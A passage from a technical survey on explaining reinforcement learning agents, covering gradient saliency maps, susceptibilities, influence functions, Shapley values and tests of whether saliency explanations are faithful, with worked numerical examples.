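In the example above, let $h=2.5$, so that $p=0.993$. Setting the activation to zero would lower the success probability by 0.493, so the activation's score should be 0.493. If the answers come only from the unaltered model, the advantage-weighted gradient is 0.0133 at every point on the path and the score is only 0.033, so averaging over the path does not correct for saturation. Dividing by the group's standard deviation raises the score, but the scores then no longer add up to a change in accuracy.

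Li and colleagues compared their ranking with a direct test that switched off random groups of neurons and recorded which groups lowered accuracy most when switched off. For Qwen, the direct test also selected 30.5% of the ranking's top neurons, against 9.1% for ordinary integrated gradients and 6.4% for a random choice. The ranking thus contains information about the effects of interventions, but most of its top neurons differ from those the direct test selected.

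The ranking took about two hours on one graphics processor for the smaller model. On a set of school maths problems, neurons chosen from 50 questions worked as well as those chosen from 500, but those chosen from a single question gave almost no improvement. A question contributes nothing if the answers in its group are all right or all wrong, because a correctness reward then gives each answer an advantage of zero.

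### Complexity in the region around the weights

For weights, a plain derivative says little after successful training. The gradient of the expected return is close to zero, for the same reason that the cart's action gradient was zero at its best action. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, instead examine how performance changes across a region around the trained weights. They sample networks with probability

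$$p(w)\propto e^{-n\beta G(w)}\,\varphi(w),$$

where $G$ is the regret, the gap between the best achievable expected return and the policy's. The factor $\varphi$ keeps the samples near the trained weights $w^*$, and $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low regret.

The average regret of these samples gives a measure of local complexity, the local learning coefficient:

$$\lambda\approx n\beta\,\bigl(\langle G\rangle-G(w^*)\bigr).$$

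If regret rises as the square of a weight's displacement, that weight contributes ½ to the coefficient, however steep the rise. A weight that has no effect on regret contributes nothing, and one whose effect grows with the fourth power of its displacement contributes ¼. The coefficient is therefore a rough measure of how many directions in weight space the policy constrains. Restricting the changes to one layer gives a coefficient for that layer.

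A susceptibility measures how a layer's complexity responds to a small change in the agent's starting states. Suppose a fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes now begins in state $s$, while the rest begin as before. The regret becomes $(1-\epsilon)G+\epsilon G_s$, where $G_s$ is the regret from that start. For any quantity $O$ that depends on the weights, differentiating its average over the sampled networks gives

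$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\left.\frac{d\langle O\rangle}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(O,\;G_s-G\bigr).$$

Elliott and colleagues choose $O$ to be the additional regret from changing one layer's weights. The covariance estimates the response without retraining the agent on different starts. They take a positive susceptibility to mean that more episodes starting from $s$ would make the layer more complex.

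### Three phases in a gridworld

The method was tested on a small maze-like task in which a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The network had three convolutional blocks, which process the picture of the grid, followed by two ordinary layers and an output layer.

Training usually passed through three phases. At first the agent ignored the picture and moved up or left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left corner and collect the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. In the third phase, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Almost all the local complexity was in the last layers during the first phase, and the convolutional blocks dominated once the agent started using the picture.

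In the first phase, the policy was the same at every position, but the susceptibilities still separated starts where moving up and left could reach the cheese from starts where it could not. An input gradient of that policy would be zero or nearly zero, so it would not show this distinction.

At the beginning of the third phase, the starts formed two clusters. One contained starts that the corner-seeking policy already handled, with the mouse below or to the right of the cheese, and the other contained starts that required new behaviour. The clusters then gradually merged, although the agent's regret hardly changed. Across ten runs, the spread of the susceptibilities shrank by a factor of about seven on average, and local complexity declined with it. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as training simplifying the network without changing its behaviour.

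Saturation could also cause part of this decline. Training can keep widening the gap between the preferred action's logit and the others after the policy has stopped making mistakes. The weights can then change more before the action changes, so the sampled networks have lower regret even if the internal computation is the same. Comparing the logit gaps at the start and end of the phase would show how much of the decline saturation could explain.

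### Checking the clusters by steering and retraining

The researchers tested whether the clusters correspond to differences in computation by changing the network's activations directly. They recorded the activations for a position, then moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse and recorded them again. They added increasing multiples of the difference between the two recordings to the original activations until the agent no longer chose to move toward the cheese.

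In agents trained with the cheese placed uniformly at random, one or two directions often stood out in the susceptibilities, and these varied from run to run. In the second ordinary layer, they were harder to steer away from than the other directions in 76% of 79 runs, but in the first convolutional block the difference was small and reversed. The training data could also determine which direction stood out. When 30% of episodes began with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, that direction alone stood out in 77% of 100 runs, compared with about 15% under uniform training.

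Steering and the susceptibilities gave different results in other tests. In a set of agents trained with the cheese in the corner half the time, the agents were harder to steer from starts to the right of or below the cheese, even in runs where the susceptibilities did not distinguish those starts. By the end of uniform training, the susceptibility test still distinguished directions in only 2 of 97 runs, but the differences in steering remained. The fact that the clusters merged is therefore not evidence that the network had come to treat all directions alike.

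A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence that susceptibilities can identify important starts. During the first phase, two lines of points stood out in the plots. They came from starts with the cheese next to the top-left corner and the mouse on the adjacent edge, where moving up and left would bring the mouse to the corner, one step from the cheese. The researchers removed these starts from training in some runs and, as a control, removed the mirror-image starts near the bottom-right corner in others.

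| Starts removed | Reached phase 3 by step 5,000 | Reached phase 3 by the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 96 of 105 |
| Control starts | 37% | 89 of 100 |
| Starts singled out by susceptibilities | 18% | 67 of 100 |

The difference between 67 and 89 runs is too large to attribute to chance, so the removed starts helped the agent learn. But the experiment doesn't show that susceptibilities are needed to find them. In these starts, an agent heading for the corner is one wrong move away from finding the cheese, whereas in the control starts it walks away from the cheese. Someone thinking about exploration might have picked the same states. A more informative control would remove starts that are equally close to accidental success but have low susceptibilities.

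Applying the method to larger agents would take a lot of computation because it requires an estimate of regret for each sampled network. Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly only because the grid was small. The results may also depend on the sampler's settings. The theory behind the complexity measure assumes environments where an optimal policy always follows an optimal trajectory, which excludes most environments with randomness. It also describes a form of Bayesian learning, but the agents learned by policy gradient.

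### Which experience taught the agent this?

The remaining possible cause to check is the training data. If a record shifts the weights by $\Delta\theta$ during an update, it changes any differentiable target $f$ by about $\nabla_\theta f\cdot\Delta\theta$. Suppose the target's gradient with respect to two weights is (3, 1). A record that shifts the weights by (0.2, −0.1) raises the target by about 0.5, and one that shifts them by (−0.1, 0.1) lowers it by about 0.2. The TracIn method adds up these effects over all the updates that used a record.

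Removing one example from a fixed dataset leaves the others unchanged, but when an agent learns by acting, each record changes the policy, which then collects different records. A bad early episode might lead a robot to avoid a staircase and so never gather the experience that would correct the mistake. The later data would look sound, and no single later record would show why the robot avoids stairs.

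Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by analysing one round of PPO training at a time, since the collected data stays fixed within a round. They use $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ as the target when explaining a decision, and the average over that round's records of the product of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and the estimated advantage when assessing learning.

A simulated car was trained to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar traffic situations, which suggests that the agent had begun to generalise between them. Near the end of training, the influence scores were mostly noise.

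The records that most hindered learning tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In the small game FrozenLake, the researchers got better estimates by replaying the game many times from each recorded state and action. Compared with these, the original estimates for many of the harmful records had the wrong sign, so the critic's errors led to errors in the policy's training.

The scores can detect these errors even though the target uses the same flawed estimates, because most of the estimates are good enough. A record scores badly when its update opposes the combined direction of the others, so the method could also penalise a rare but correct discovery. Removing low-scoring records still cut the number of training rounds needed to match ordinary PPO by 20–67%, while removing random records made training worse. The researchers tried several removal rates and reported the best, so a new task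 might benefit less.

### Following a record beyond its own round

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend the analysis to later rounds. They ask how the final policy would differ if one update had omitted a record. Let $\Delta$ be the resulting shift in the weights. At each subsequent update in a later round, it changes to

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=(I-\eta H)\,\Delta+B\,\Delta_0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and $\Delta_0$ is the shift at the start of the round. The first term carries the shift through the optimisation. The second accounts for the different data that the altered policy would collect. A sampled record has no derivative, but its probability does, so the log-derivative identity solves this problem too.

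With a single weight and a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 5 halves the shift at every update, leaving about a thousandth of it after ten updates. A curvature of −5 multiplies the shift by 1.5 at every update, or by about 58 after ten. A record's immediate effect is therefore a poor guide to its lasting effect. In a lunar-landing game, Liu and colleagues found records that appeared harmful within their own round but helped the agent in the long run. The one-round method also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

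They checked the scores by removing groups of records, retraining, and comparing the predicted and actual rankings of the effects. A perfect prediction would have a rank correlation of 1.

| Method | Ant (four-legged robot) | HalfCheetah (running robot) |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the effect on later data | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the effect on later data | 0.192 | 0.218 |

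RL-IF does better than TracIn, but correlations of about 0.2 are too low to support confident claims about individual records. Including the effect on later data made almost no difference, but this test was unlikely to reveal one because it covered only two consecutive rounds, so removing a record could alter at most one later collection of data. The researchers also prove that this effect stays relatively small if the learning rate shrinks from round to round. They leave open when it might dominate, as it would for the robot that avoids stairs.

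Filtering data with RL-IF over windows of up to five rounds let agents match ordinary PPO with 25–55% less experience on six tasks. Filtering requires training twice on each window, and on two of the six tasks it took longer overall. The calculation is first-order, so it may fail when removing a record would substantially change the course of training. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but the agents learned with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates.

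### The value of an episode depends on the learning algorithm

Even an exact calculation would give an episode's value only for a particular learning method. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control*, using a simulated system with a position and a velocity, much like the cart. They gave each of 50 recorded episodes a Shapley value for its contribution to the controller's final performance.

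To identify how a system works, an engineer would prefer episodes that move it in many different ways. The researchers measured this by summing the products of all pairs of states and actions into a matrix and taking its smallest eigenvalue, which is low if the episode leaves some combination of them almost unexplored. With a basic policy gradient algorithm, episodes that were more informative by this measure tended to have lower value (correlation −0.38). When the researchers rescaled the states so that all directions varied equally, the correlation became +0.29.

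Their explanation is that informative episodes give less noisy gradients, and noise helps the basic algorithm escape from poor regions of weight space. Rescaling evens out the noise, so the information matters more. The reversal is good evidence that value depends on the algorithm, but the evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. Information had a correlation of −0.38 with gradient noise, and noise had a correlation of +0.38 with value. If information affected value only through noise, and the relationships were roughly linear, the correlation between information and value would be about −0.14, much weaker than the observed −0.38.

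The training procedure also gave the controller little opportunity to escape from anything. Eighty percent of the evaluations used a single gradient step. The others used 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001, which can move each of the controller's weights by only about 0.005.

The Shapley values were a poor guide to which episodes to keep. Training on all 50 episodes gave a return of about −16,000. Removing a random fifth lowered it to −37,000, but removing the fifth with the lowest Shapley values lowered it to −222,000. Removing episodes by a simpler score, the loss in performance when a single episode is left out, lowered it to −49,000, which is also worse than random removal. Li and colleagues point out that Shapley values average over training sets of all sizes, whereas someone pruning data needs to know an episode's effect on the nearly complete set. Exact Shapley values for 50 episodes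 would require training on about $10^{15}$ subsets, so the published values are estimates from a small sample of subsets.

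## Tests of whether gradient explanations are faithful

A correctly computed saliency map can still lead its reader to a false explanation. The derivative is exact, but many methods modify it, and the reader then has to infer a reason from the highlighted pixels, such as "the agent is aiming at the gap in the wall". Researchers use four kinds of test to check the maps and the explanations people draw from them.

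| Test | What the researcher changes | Sign of failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | The network's weights | The map stays much the same | Whether the map describes the trained network correctly |
| Deletion or insertion | Pixels, in the order of the map's ranking | The output changes no faster than with a random order | Whether the network treats real screens the same way |
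| Environment intervention | Objects in the game | Saliency or behaviour does not change as the explanation predicts | Whether the explanation holds in other situations |
| Prediction by people | Whether people see the map | People predict the agent no better with the map | Whether the map reflects the network's computation |

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the weight randomisation test for image classifiers in 2018. The researcher replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and computes a new map for the same picture, then randomises the next layer too, and so on down to the input. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that barely changes cannot depend on that learning. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back, did badly. Its maps seemed to trace outlines in the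 picture, as an edge detector would.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested whether the maps from five perturbation methods depend on an agent's learned weights. They used DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and 1,000 screens from each game. Most of the maps depended on the weights, but those from the blur method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. Measuring only the chosen action's Q-value, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, made the maps far more dependent on the weights.

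The blur method's formula suggests why. Apart from constants, the last layer computes the outputs as $Wh$, where $h$ is the list of hidden activations. If blurring a patch changes $h$ by $\Delta h$, the patch scores $\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2$. When $W$ consists of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $m$ actions, the average score is

$$\tfrac12\,m\,\sigma^2\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2 .$$

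The patches that change the hidden activations most therefore still tend to score highest, regardless of what the last layer had learned. The change in one action's output is a weighted sum of the entries of $\Delta h$, so its sign and size depend much more on the weights.

A test can also raise a false alarm. LIME, which divides the screen into segments and gives each segment a single score, looked unresponsive on one of the three similarity measures. This happened because that measure compares edges, and all LIME maps of a given screen share the same segment boundaries.

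Passing this test is weak evidence. A map could depend on the weights in a meaningless way and still pass.

### Uncovering the highest-ranked pixels

Huber and colleagues used an insertion test instead of a deletion test, which hides the top-ranked pixels, because perturbation maps already come from hiding pixels. The insertion test starts from a screen of solid black or random noise and uncovers 84 of the 7,056 pixels at a time, in the map's ranking order. At each step, the researchers record the output for the action the agent chose on the full screen. A good ranking restores the output early, which gives a large area under the curve.

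The tests measured both the Q-value and the advantage, because a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. The table shows average areas for Ms. Pac-Man. Occlusion covers square patches with a single colour and measures how far the chosen action's Q-value falls.

| Output measured | Ranking | Hidden pixels black | Hidden pixels random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
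| Q-value | Occlusion with grey patches | Close to random order | 2.98 |
| Q-value | Random order | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Advantage | SARFA with black patches | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Advantage | SARFA with blur | Close to random order | 1.12 |
| Advantage | Random order | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Each version did well only on one kind of hidden pixel, so the choice of test could make the same method look excellent or useless. No method did well on all the measures. In the main comparison, a random order beat every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders when the hidden pixels were random and the output was the advantage.

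High scores are also hard to interpret. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by that of the full screen, so a fully recovered curve reaches 1. An average of 3.08 suggests that the network predicted much more reward for partly hidden screens than for the full one, so it probably doesn't respond sensibly to such images. The researchers also tuned the methods' settings to do well on the insertion test, trying 4,918 combinations, which makes the final scores less independent as evidence.

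A method that changes one input at a time can miss the effect of redundant inputs, even when every input is realistic. Suppose a heater with a target of 20 degrees sets its power by the colder of two thermometers, and both read 15. Changing either reading to 20 leaves the power at 2.5 kW, so the method gives both thermometers a score of zero, although together they determine the power.

### Judging gradient maps by eye

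Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared by eye the maps from plain gradients, guided backpropagation and four versions of Grad-CAM on agents for Breakout and Seaquest. Plain gradients were too noisy to be much use for debugging, and guided backpropagation gave the clearest and steadiest maps. Grad-CAM is supposed to show the evidence for a particular action, but the researchers saw no link between the highlighted objects and the action taken. For example, it did not emphasise a fish that the agent was avoiding or hunting, as they had expected it to.

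Rosynski and colleagues argue that the edge-detector criticism of guided backpropagation does not seem to apply to reinforcement learning. Their experiments support this only weakly, because they did not randomise the trained agents' weights, and an edge detector would also pick out fish against plain water. One agent's maps responded strongly to fish at one depth and hardly at all to fish elsewhere, which is harder to explain as edge detection. That agent stayed at a fixed depth and shot at whatever came along.

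Their debugging provides better evidence. One Seaquest agent had separate branches for the value of the state and the advantage of each action, and nothing about its score of over 3,000 points suggested a fault. Guided backpropagation showed strong but disordered gradients in the value branch, where the researchers then found two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the branches. In another agent, they traced a failure to learn to a pair of layers that no gradient was reaching, and replacing those layers solved the problem. In both cases they used the map to decide where to look, then confirmed the diagnosis by checking the code or making a repair.

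They also recommend one of their Grad-CAM variants as an early sign of learning. It highlighted game objects after 325 episodes, while rewards did not clearly improve until about 1,500. But without a map from an untrained network to compare, we can't tell whether the highlights came from learning.

### A change of strategy that plain gradients missed

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) followed six Breakout agents through training. They saved each network at 200 stages and computed maps for the same 500 recorded screens at each one. Layer-wise relevance propagation showed the ball becoming important first, then the paddle. After 40 to 50 stages, relevance began to rise in the tunnels, which the researchers defined as the cleared bricks in the leftmost and rightmost columns. This rise matched a change in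 play, as the agents learned to send the ball through a tunnel and let it bounce around above the wall.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the analysis with plain gradients, the tunnels received no attribution at any stage. The gradient was also larger beside the ball than on it. They explain that the gradient marks where a ball would change the Q-value most, rather than where the ball is.

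An input can matter even when its gradient is zero, as with the heater at its limit, so a blank area in a gradient map is poor evidence that the agent ignores that part of the input.

However, the relevance in the tunnels partly reflects a choice by the researchers. Cleared bricks are black, with a brightness of zero, so the usual rule would give them no relevance. In the bottom layer, the researchers therefore divided each neuron's relevance $R$ among its pixels according to the squared weights:

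$$R_i=\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}\,R .$$

If a neuron with relevance 10 has weights of 2 and 1 on two pixels, the pixels receive 8 and 2, whether they are bright or black. So relevance in a tunnel shows that neurons covering it contributed to the output, but not what those neurons responded to. The tunnels were always at the sides, too, so the result can't distinguish a response to the gap from a response to its location.

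### Moving the tunnel

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested that distinction by moving the wall. They had first surveyed how researchers used saliency maps. In 11 of 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that relied on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence, and one of those experiments only collected more saliency maps. None of the 21 claims based on plain gradients had such support. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

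Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow. A researcher can then change the state of the game, for example by moving a wall, and let the game draw the new screen. This produces a coherent picture, whereas blurring pixels can produce one that the game never would. Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations on agents trained with A2C, including agents that play Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man.

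| Explanation | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels | Shifted or mirrored the wall | Saliency at the tunnel weakened or strengthened depending on its position |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Fixed, reset, randomised or counted down the score | Reward fell by varying amounts, while the score's saliency hardly changed |
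| The Amidar agent recognises nearby enemies | Moved enemies closer or further away | Saliency showed almost no dependence on distance |

The Breakout result contradicts the idea that the agent responds the same way to tunnels wherever they appear. But the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels on the side where it usually digs them.

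For the Amidar score, Atrey and colleagues emphasise that behaviour changed while saliency did not. Changes in reward and in saliency were only weakly correlated, at 0.04 to 0.27. This alone doesn't make the saliency map wrong, because a sensitivity can stay constant while the feature's value changes the decision. In the earlier heater example, the derivative of power with respect to price is −4 kW per euro at every price, so a higher price lowers the power without changing the derivative. The loss of reward confirms that the agent depended on the displayed score, as the map suggested. The map could not show whether the agent used the score as a guide through the maze or in some other way.

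The third experiment shows the value of intervening. In 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies tended to be more salient when it was closer, with a correlation of −0.28 between saliency and distance. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was only −0.03, so something else about the recorded frames must have produced the original pattern.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it on their own. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021) call this conclusion contentious in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They object that the test does not work for agents with memory, and that it judges a map by whether it agrees with human inspection, when the map should show what the model relies on. Atrey and colleagues largely concede the first point, because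 an agent with memory may carry over the effects of repeated interventions. The second point is also right, because a map can be accurate even if someone draws a false explanation from it. But the survey was about those explanations, and almost none of them had been tested.

### Changing the gradient without changing the behaviour

Some limits follow from the mathematics and need no experiment. Like the brighter screen in the earlier example, any function $c(s)$ added to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged:

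$$\frac{e^{z_a+c(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b+c(s)}}=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}} .$$

However, the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla_s c$, so a suitable choice of $c$ could give the chosen action's logit any smooth gradient map without altering the agent's behaviour.

Suppose a thermostat's logit for "on" is $3(20-T)$ and its logit for "off" is zero. If we add $200p$ to both, where $p$ is the price of electricity in euros, the thermostat behaves exactly as before. With the normal variations from earlier (2 degrees and 0.05 euros), temperature scores 6 on the "on" logit and price scores 10, so the map ranks price first even though it has no influence on what the thermostat does.

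The argument rules out inferring behaviour from the gradient of a single logit, but not from gradients of probabilities or logit differences, where $c$ cancels. Adding a function of the state to all Q-values also leaves the preferred action unchanged, but it changes the predicted return, so the shift matters when explaining that prediction.

Trained agents show a similar effect even when no one has tampered with them. In the benchmark by Huber and colleagues, every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the displayed game score, and none of the SARFA maps they examined highlighted it. The score reflects how well the game is going, which affects the Q-values of all actions together, and SARFA removes such common effects.

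### Scores that fit opposite behaviours

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods with two properties: the scores add up to the difference between the output and its value at a baseline, and the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

For example, suppose two heaters each run at 3 kW when the room is at 14 degrees and are off at 20 degrees. Temperature is their only input, so if scores must add up to the change in output from a 20-degree baseline, temperature gets a score of 3 kW for both heaters. If the room cools to 13 degrees, the first heater's power rises to 3.5 kW, but a fault in the second cuts its power to 2 kW. Because the score is the same for both, it can't be used to predict whether power will rise or fall.

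The theorem extends this to many inputs. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, inferring a model's local behaviour from such scores can be no better than random guessing. This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be informative for the networks that training usually produces. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which correctly gives the effect of a very small change. Running the model on the changed input gives the effect of a larger change. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question precisely and evaluating the model directly.

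### Training a policy to have clean gradients

One response to noisy gradients is to change the policy. In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) train a new policy to imitate an existing one while keeping its gradient small wherever the old policy's blur map is faint. The loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\{B_i\le 0.1\}\,M_i+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{new}}),$$

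where $B_i$ is the old policy's blur score for pixel $i$ and $M_i$ is the new policy's gradient score, both scaled so that the largest value in the map is 1. The second term penalises differences between the two policies' action probabilities.

The main benefit is speed. In a driving simulator with a new camera image every 0.05 seconds, a blur map took 0.97 seconds to compute, so it was about 19 images out of date by the time it was ready. A gradient map took 0.002 seconds. The new policies performed about as well as the originals.

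The researchers tested the maps on a small task in which a red agent must fetch a green object. They counted the agent and the target as important and the empty floor as unimportant, and calculated the AUC, which is 1 if every important pixel ranks above every unimportant one. Plain gradients scored 0.840 on the original policy and 0.997 on the new one, compared with 0.989 for the blur method. Guided backpropagation scored 0.993 on the original policy, but it may do little more than trace edges, which could be enough to score well here because empty floor has few edges. The researchers also left the two distractor objects out of the score because their importance was uncertain. Telling the target from the distractors is the harder part of the task, so a high AUC is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

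The noise in the old map reflected real sensitivity of the old policy. Two policies can choose the same actions on every screen that occurs in play and still respond differently to small changes that never occur there, so the new policy's map does not explain the old policy. It can faithfully explain the new policy if training really made that policy insensitive to the penalised pixels, and some evidence suggests that it did. The new policies withstood four kinds of adversarial perturbation much better than the originals, and better than policies trained only to imitate. But these perturbation methods follow gradients to find weak points, so flattening the gradient may also have made those points harder to find. Tests with larger, ordinary changes to the picture would be more convincing.

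The printed formula for the gradient score also has a blind spot. Before scaling, it is

$$\Bigl|\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}{\partial s_i}\Bigr|=\tfrac12\,\Bigl|\frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)^2\Bigr| ,$$

which measures how a pixel affects the policy's confidence, not which action it favours. Suppose a car turns left with probability 0.45, turns right with probability 0.45 and goes straight otherwise. If a pixel raises the probability of "left" at a rate of 0.2 and lowers "right" at the same rate, the terms are 0.09 and −0.09, and the pixel scores zero. The map would omit the obstacle that decides which way the car turns. Xing and colleagues did not apply weight randomisation or a deletion test to the new policies. A deletion test might have exposed such an omission.

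### Asking people to predict the agent

A researcher can test whether saliency maps help people by showing one group an agent's play with the maps and another group the same play without them. Both groups then predict the agent's actions in new situations. The researcher has to measure trust separately. A useful map should raise people's trust in a sound agent and lower it in a faulty one.

The results so far are modest. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson et al., 2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent playing a simple strategy game. Only participants who saw both saliency maps and charts of expected rewards understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021) combined saliency maps with short summaries of an agent's play. Choosing important moments for the summaries helped people,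 but adding the maps usually made no significant difference. The chess study by Puri and colleagues measured how well people solved puzzles rather than how well they predicted an agent.

Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may measure only how convincing a saliency map looks. A study could check for this by also giving one group maps from a network with randomised weights. If that group predicted the agent's behaviour as well as a group given the trained network's maps, any benefit from the maps could not have come from what the trained network had learned.

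Agreement with human attention is also an unreliable test of faithfulness. Saulières describes a study in which agents' saliency maps became more like human visual attention as training progressed. This may help explain an agent's failures, but a method that highlighted every moving object would also match human gaze fairly well, whether or not the agent used those objects.

### From maps to hypotheses, and the missing ground truth

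More recent work has mostly followed the advice of Atrey and colleagues. Beylier and colleagues cite Atrey's survey and accept that saliency alone can't establish whether a policy uses a feature, so they paired their saliency maps with behavioural tests such as the recoloured bricks. Besides games, they applied this approach to a simulated human body with visual and bodily senses, and found agents that had overfitted to redundant senses.

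Lapuschkin and colleagues had already used such a test to confirm what relevance maps suggested about an older type of image classifier. The maps highlighted a source tag that appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

Even a successful intervention doesn't reveal the full mechanism inside a network, so researchers still have no known answer to check a map against. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) propose testing explanation methods on the game console itself. They rebuilt the console as a differentiable program that exactly reproduces a reference emulator's memory and screen on 64 games. A researcher can ask which byte of a game's code affects a pixel, then compare the answer with the known program.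 So far they have published only a qualitative study of gradients, which examines how the joystick controls the screen.

The console's logic consists of bits, which have no slopes, so the program runs the exact logic forwards but uses a smooth approximation to compute gradients. For a branch in the game's code, the approximation is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha z})$, where $z$ represents the branch condition and the researcher chooses $\alpha$. At $z=0.25$, the slope is 0.47 for $\alpha=2$, 0.89 for $\alpha=6$ and 0.13 for $\alpha=20$, although the game runs identically each time. The console can show whether a method finds the right byte, but it provides no single correct gradient. A method that succeeds on the console's hand-designed logic may still fail on a trained network.

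## Comparison with other ways of explaining sequential decisions

Many methods explain an agent's decisions without using gradients. They are used to answer different questions and require different kinds of access, so we will compare them on the same failure.

Suppose a delivery robot hits a parked bicycle because it brakes late. It makes a decision every two metres and needs two metres to stop. Its network has learned the equivalent of giving the action "brake" a score of

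$$4-d-2L,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres and $L$ is 1 if the delivery is late and 0 otherwise. The robot brakes when the score is positive, which means within 4 metres if it is on time but only within 2 metres if it is late. On the day of the accident it was late, because a language model that dispatches the robots had sent it to a locked gate first. At 3 metres it drove on, and at 1 metre it could no longer stop in time. An engineer who doesn't know the rule wants to explain the decision at 3 metres.

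The gradient of the score is −1 per metre and −2 for lateness. If the recordings contain distances of 1, 3 and 5 metres equally often and the robot is late half the time, the standard deviations are 1.6 metres and 0.5. Multiplying the size of each gradient by the standard deviation gives 1.6 for distance and 1 for lateness, so distance ranks first. This is a correct measure of sensitivity, but the engineer cannot learn from it that an on-time robot would have braked at the same spot.

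| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Computing cost | Treatment of time | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | How does an output respond to a small change? | Weights | One backward pass per output | One step at a time | Exact, but only for small changes |
| Shapley values | How much did knowing each feature contribute? | Outputs, and the states the agent visits | Doubles with each feature, unless extra networks approximate it | One step, or the return from that step on | Approximations match exact values in small tasks |
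| Substitute policies | What simple rule does the agent roughly follow? | Recorded decisions, sometimes Q-values | One extra training run | One step at a time | Similar returns, or agreement with the agent's actions |
| Counterfactual search | What is the smallest change that alters the action? | Outputs only | Grows with the number of states searched | One step at a time | Exact for the states searched |
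| Summaries | What does the agent or team do, and in what order? | Recordings, sometimes Q-values | Low | Whole episodes | Correct for the recorded episodes |
| Reward decomposition | Which kind of reward favoured the action? | Separate records of each kind of reward | One critic per kind | All predicted future rewards | Depends on the accuracy of the critics |
| Probes and steering | What does the network represent, and does it use it? | Activations | Small classifiers, then reruns | Can reveal plans many steps ahead | Changing the activations changes behaviour as predicted |
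| Logs and replay | Which agent and step caused the failure? | Logs, and a way to rerun the task | Many reruns | Whole episodes | The corrected run succeeds |

### Shapley values

Triantafyllou and colleagues used Shapley values to divide an effect among agents. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) divides credit among the features of a state, averaging over the orders in which the features could become known.

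SVERL applies Shapley values to three separate targets: the action an agent takes, the return it achieves, and the return a critic predicts. Its developers argue that earlier Shapley methods often confused these targets and did not explain the achieved return.

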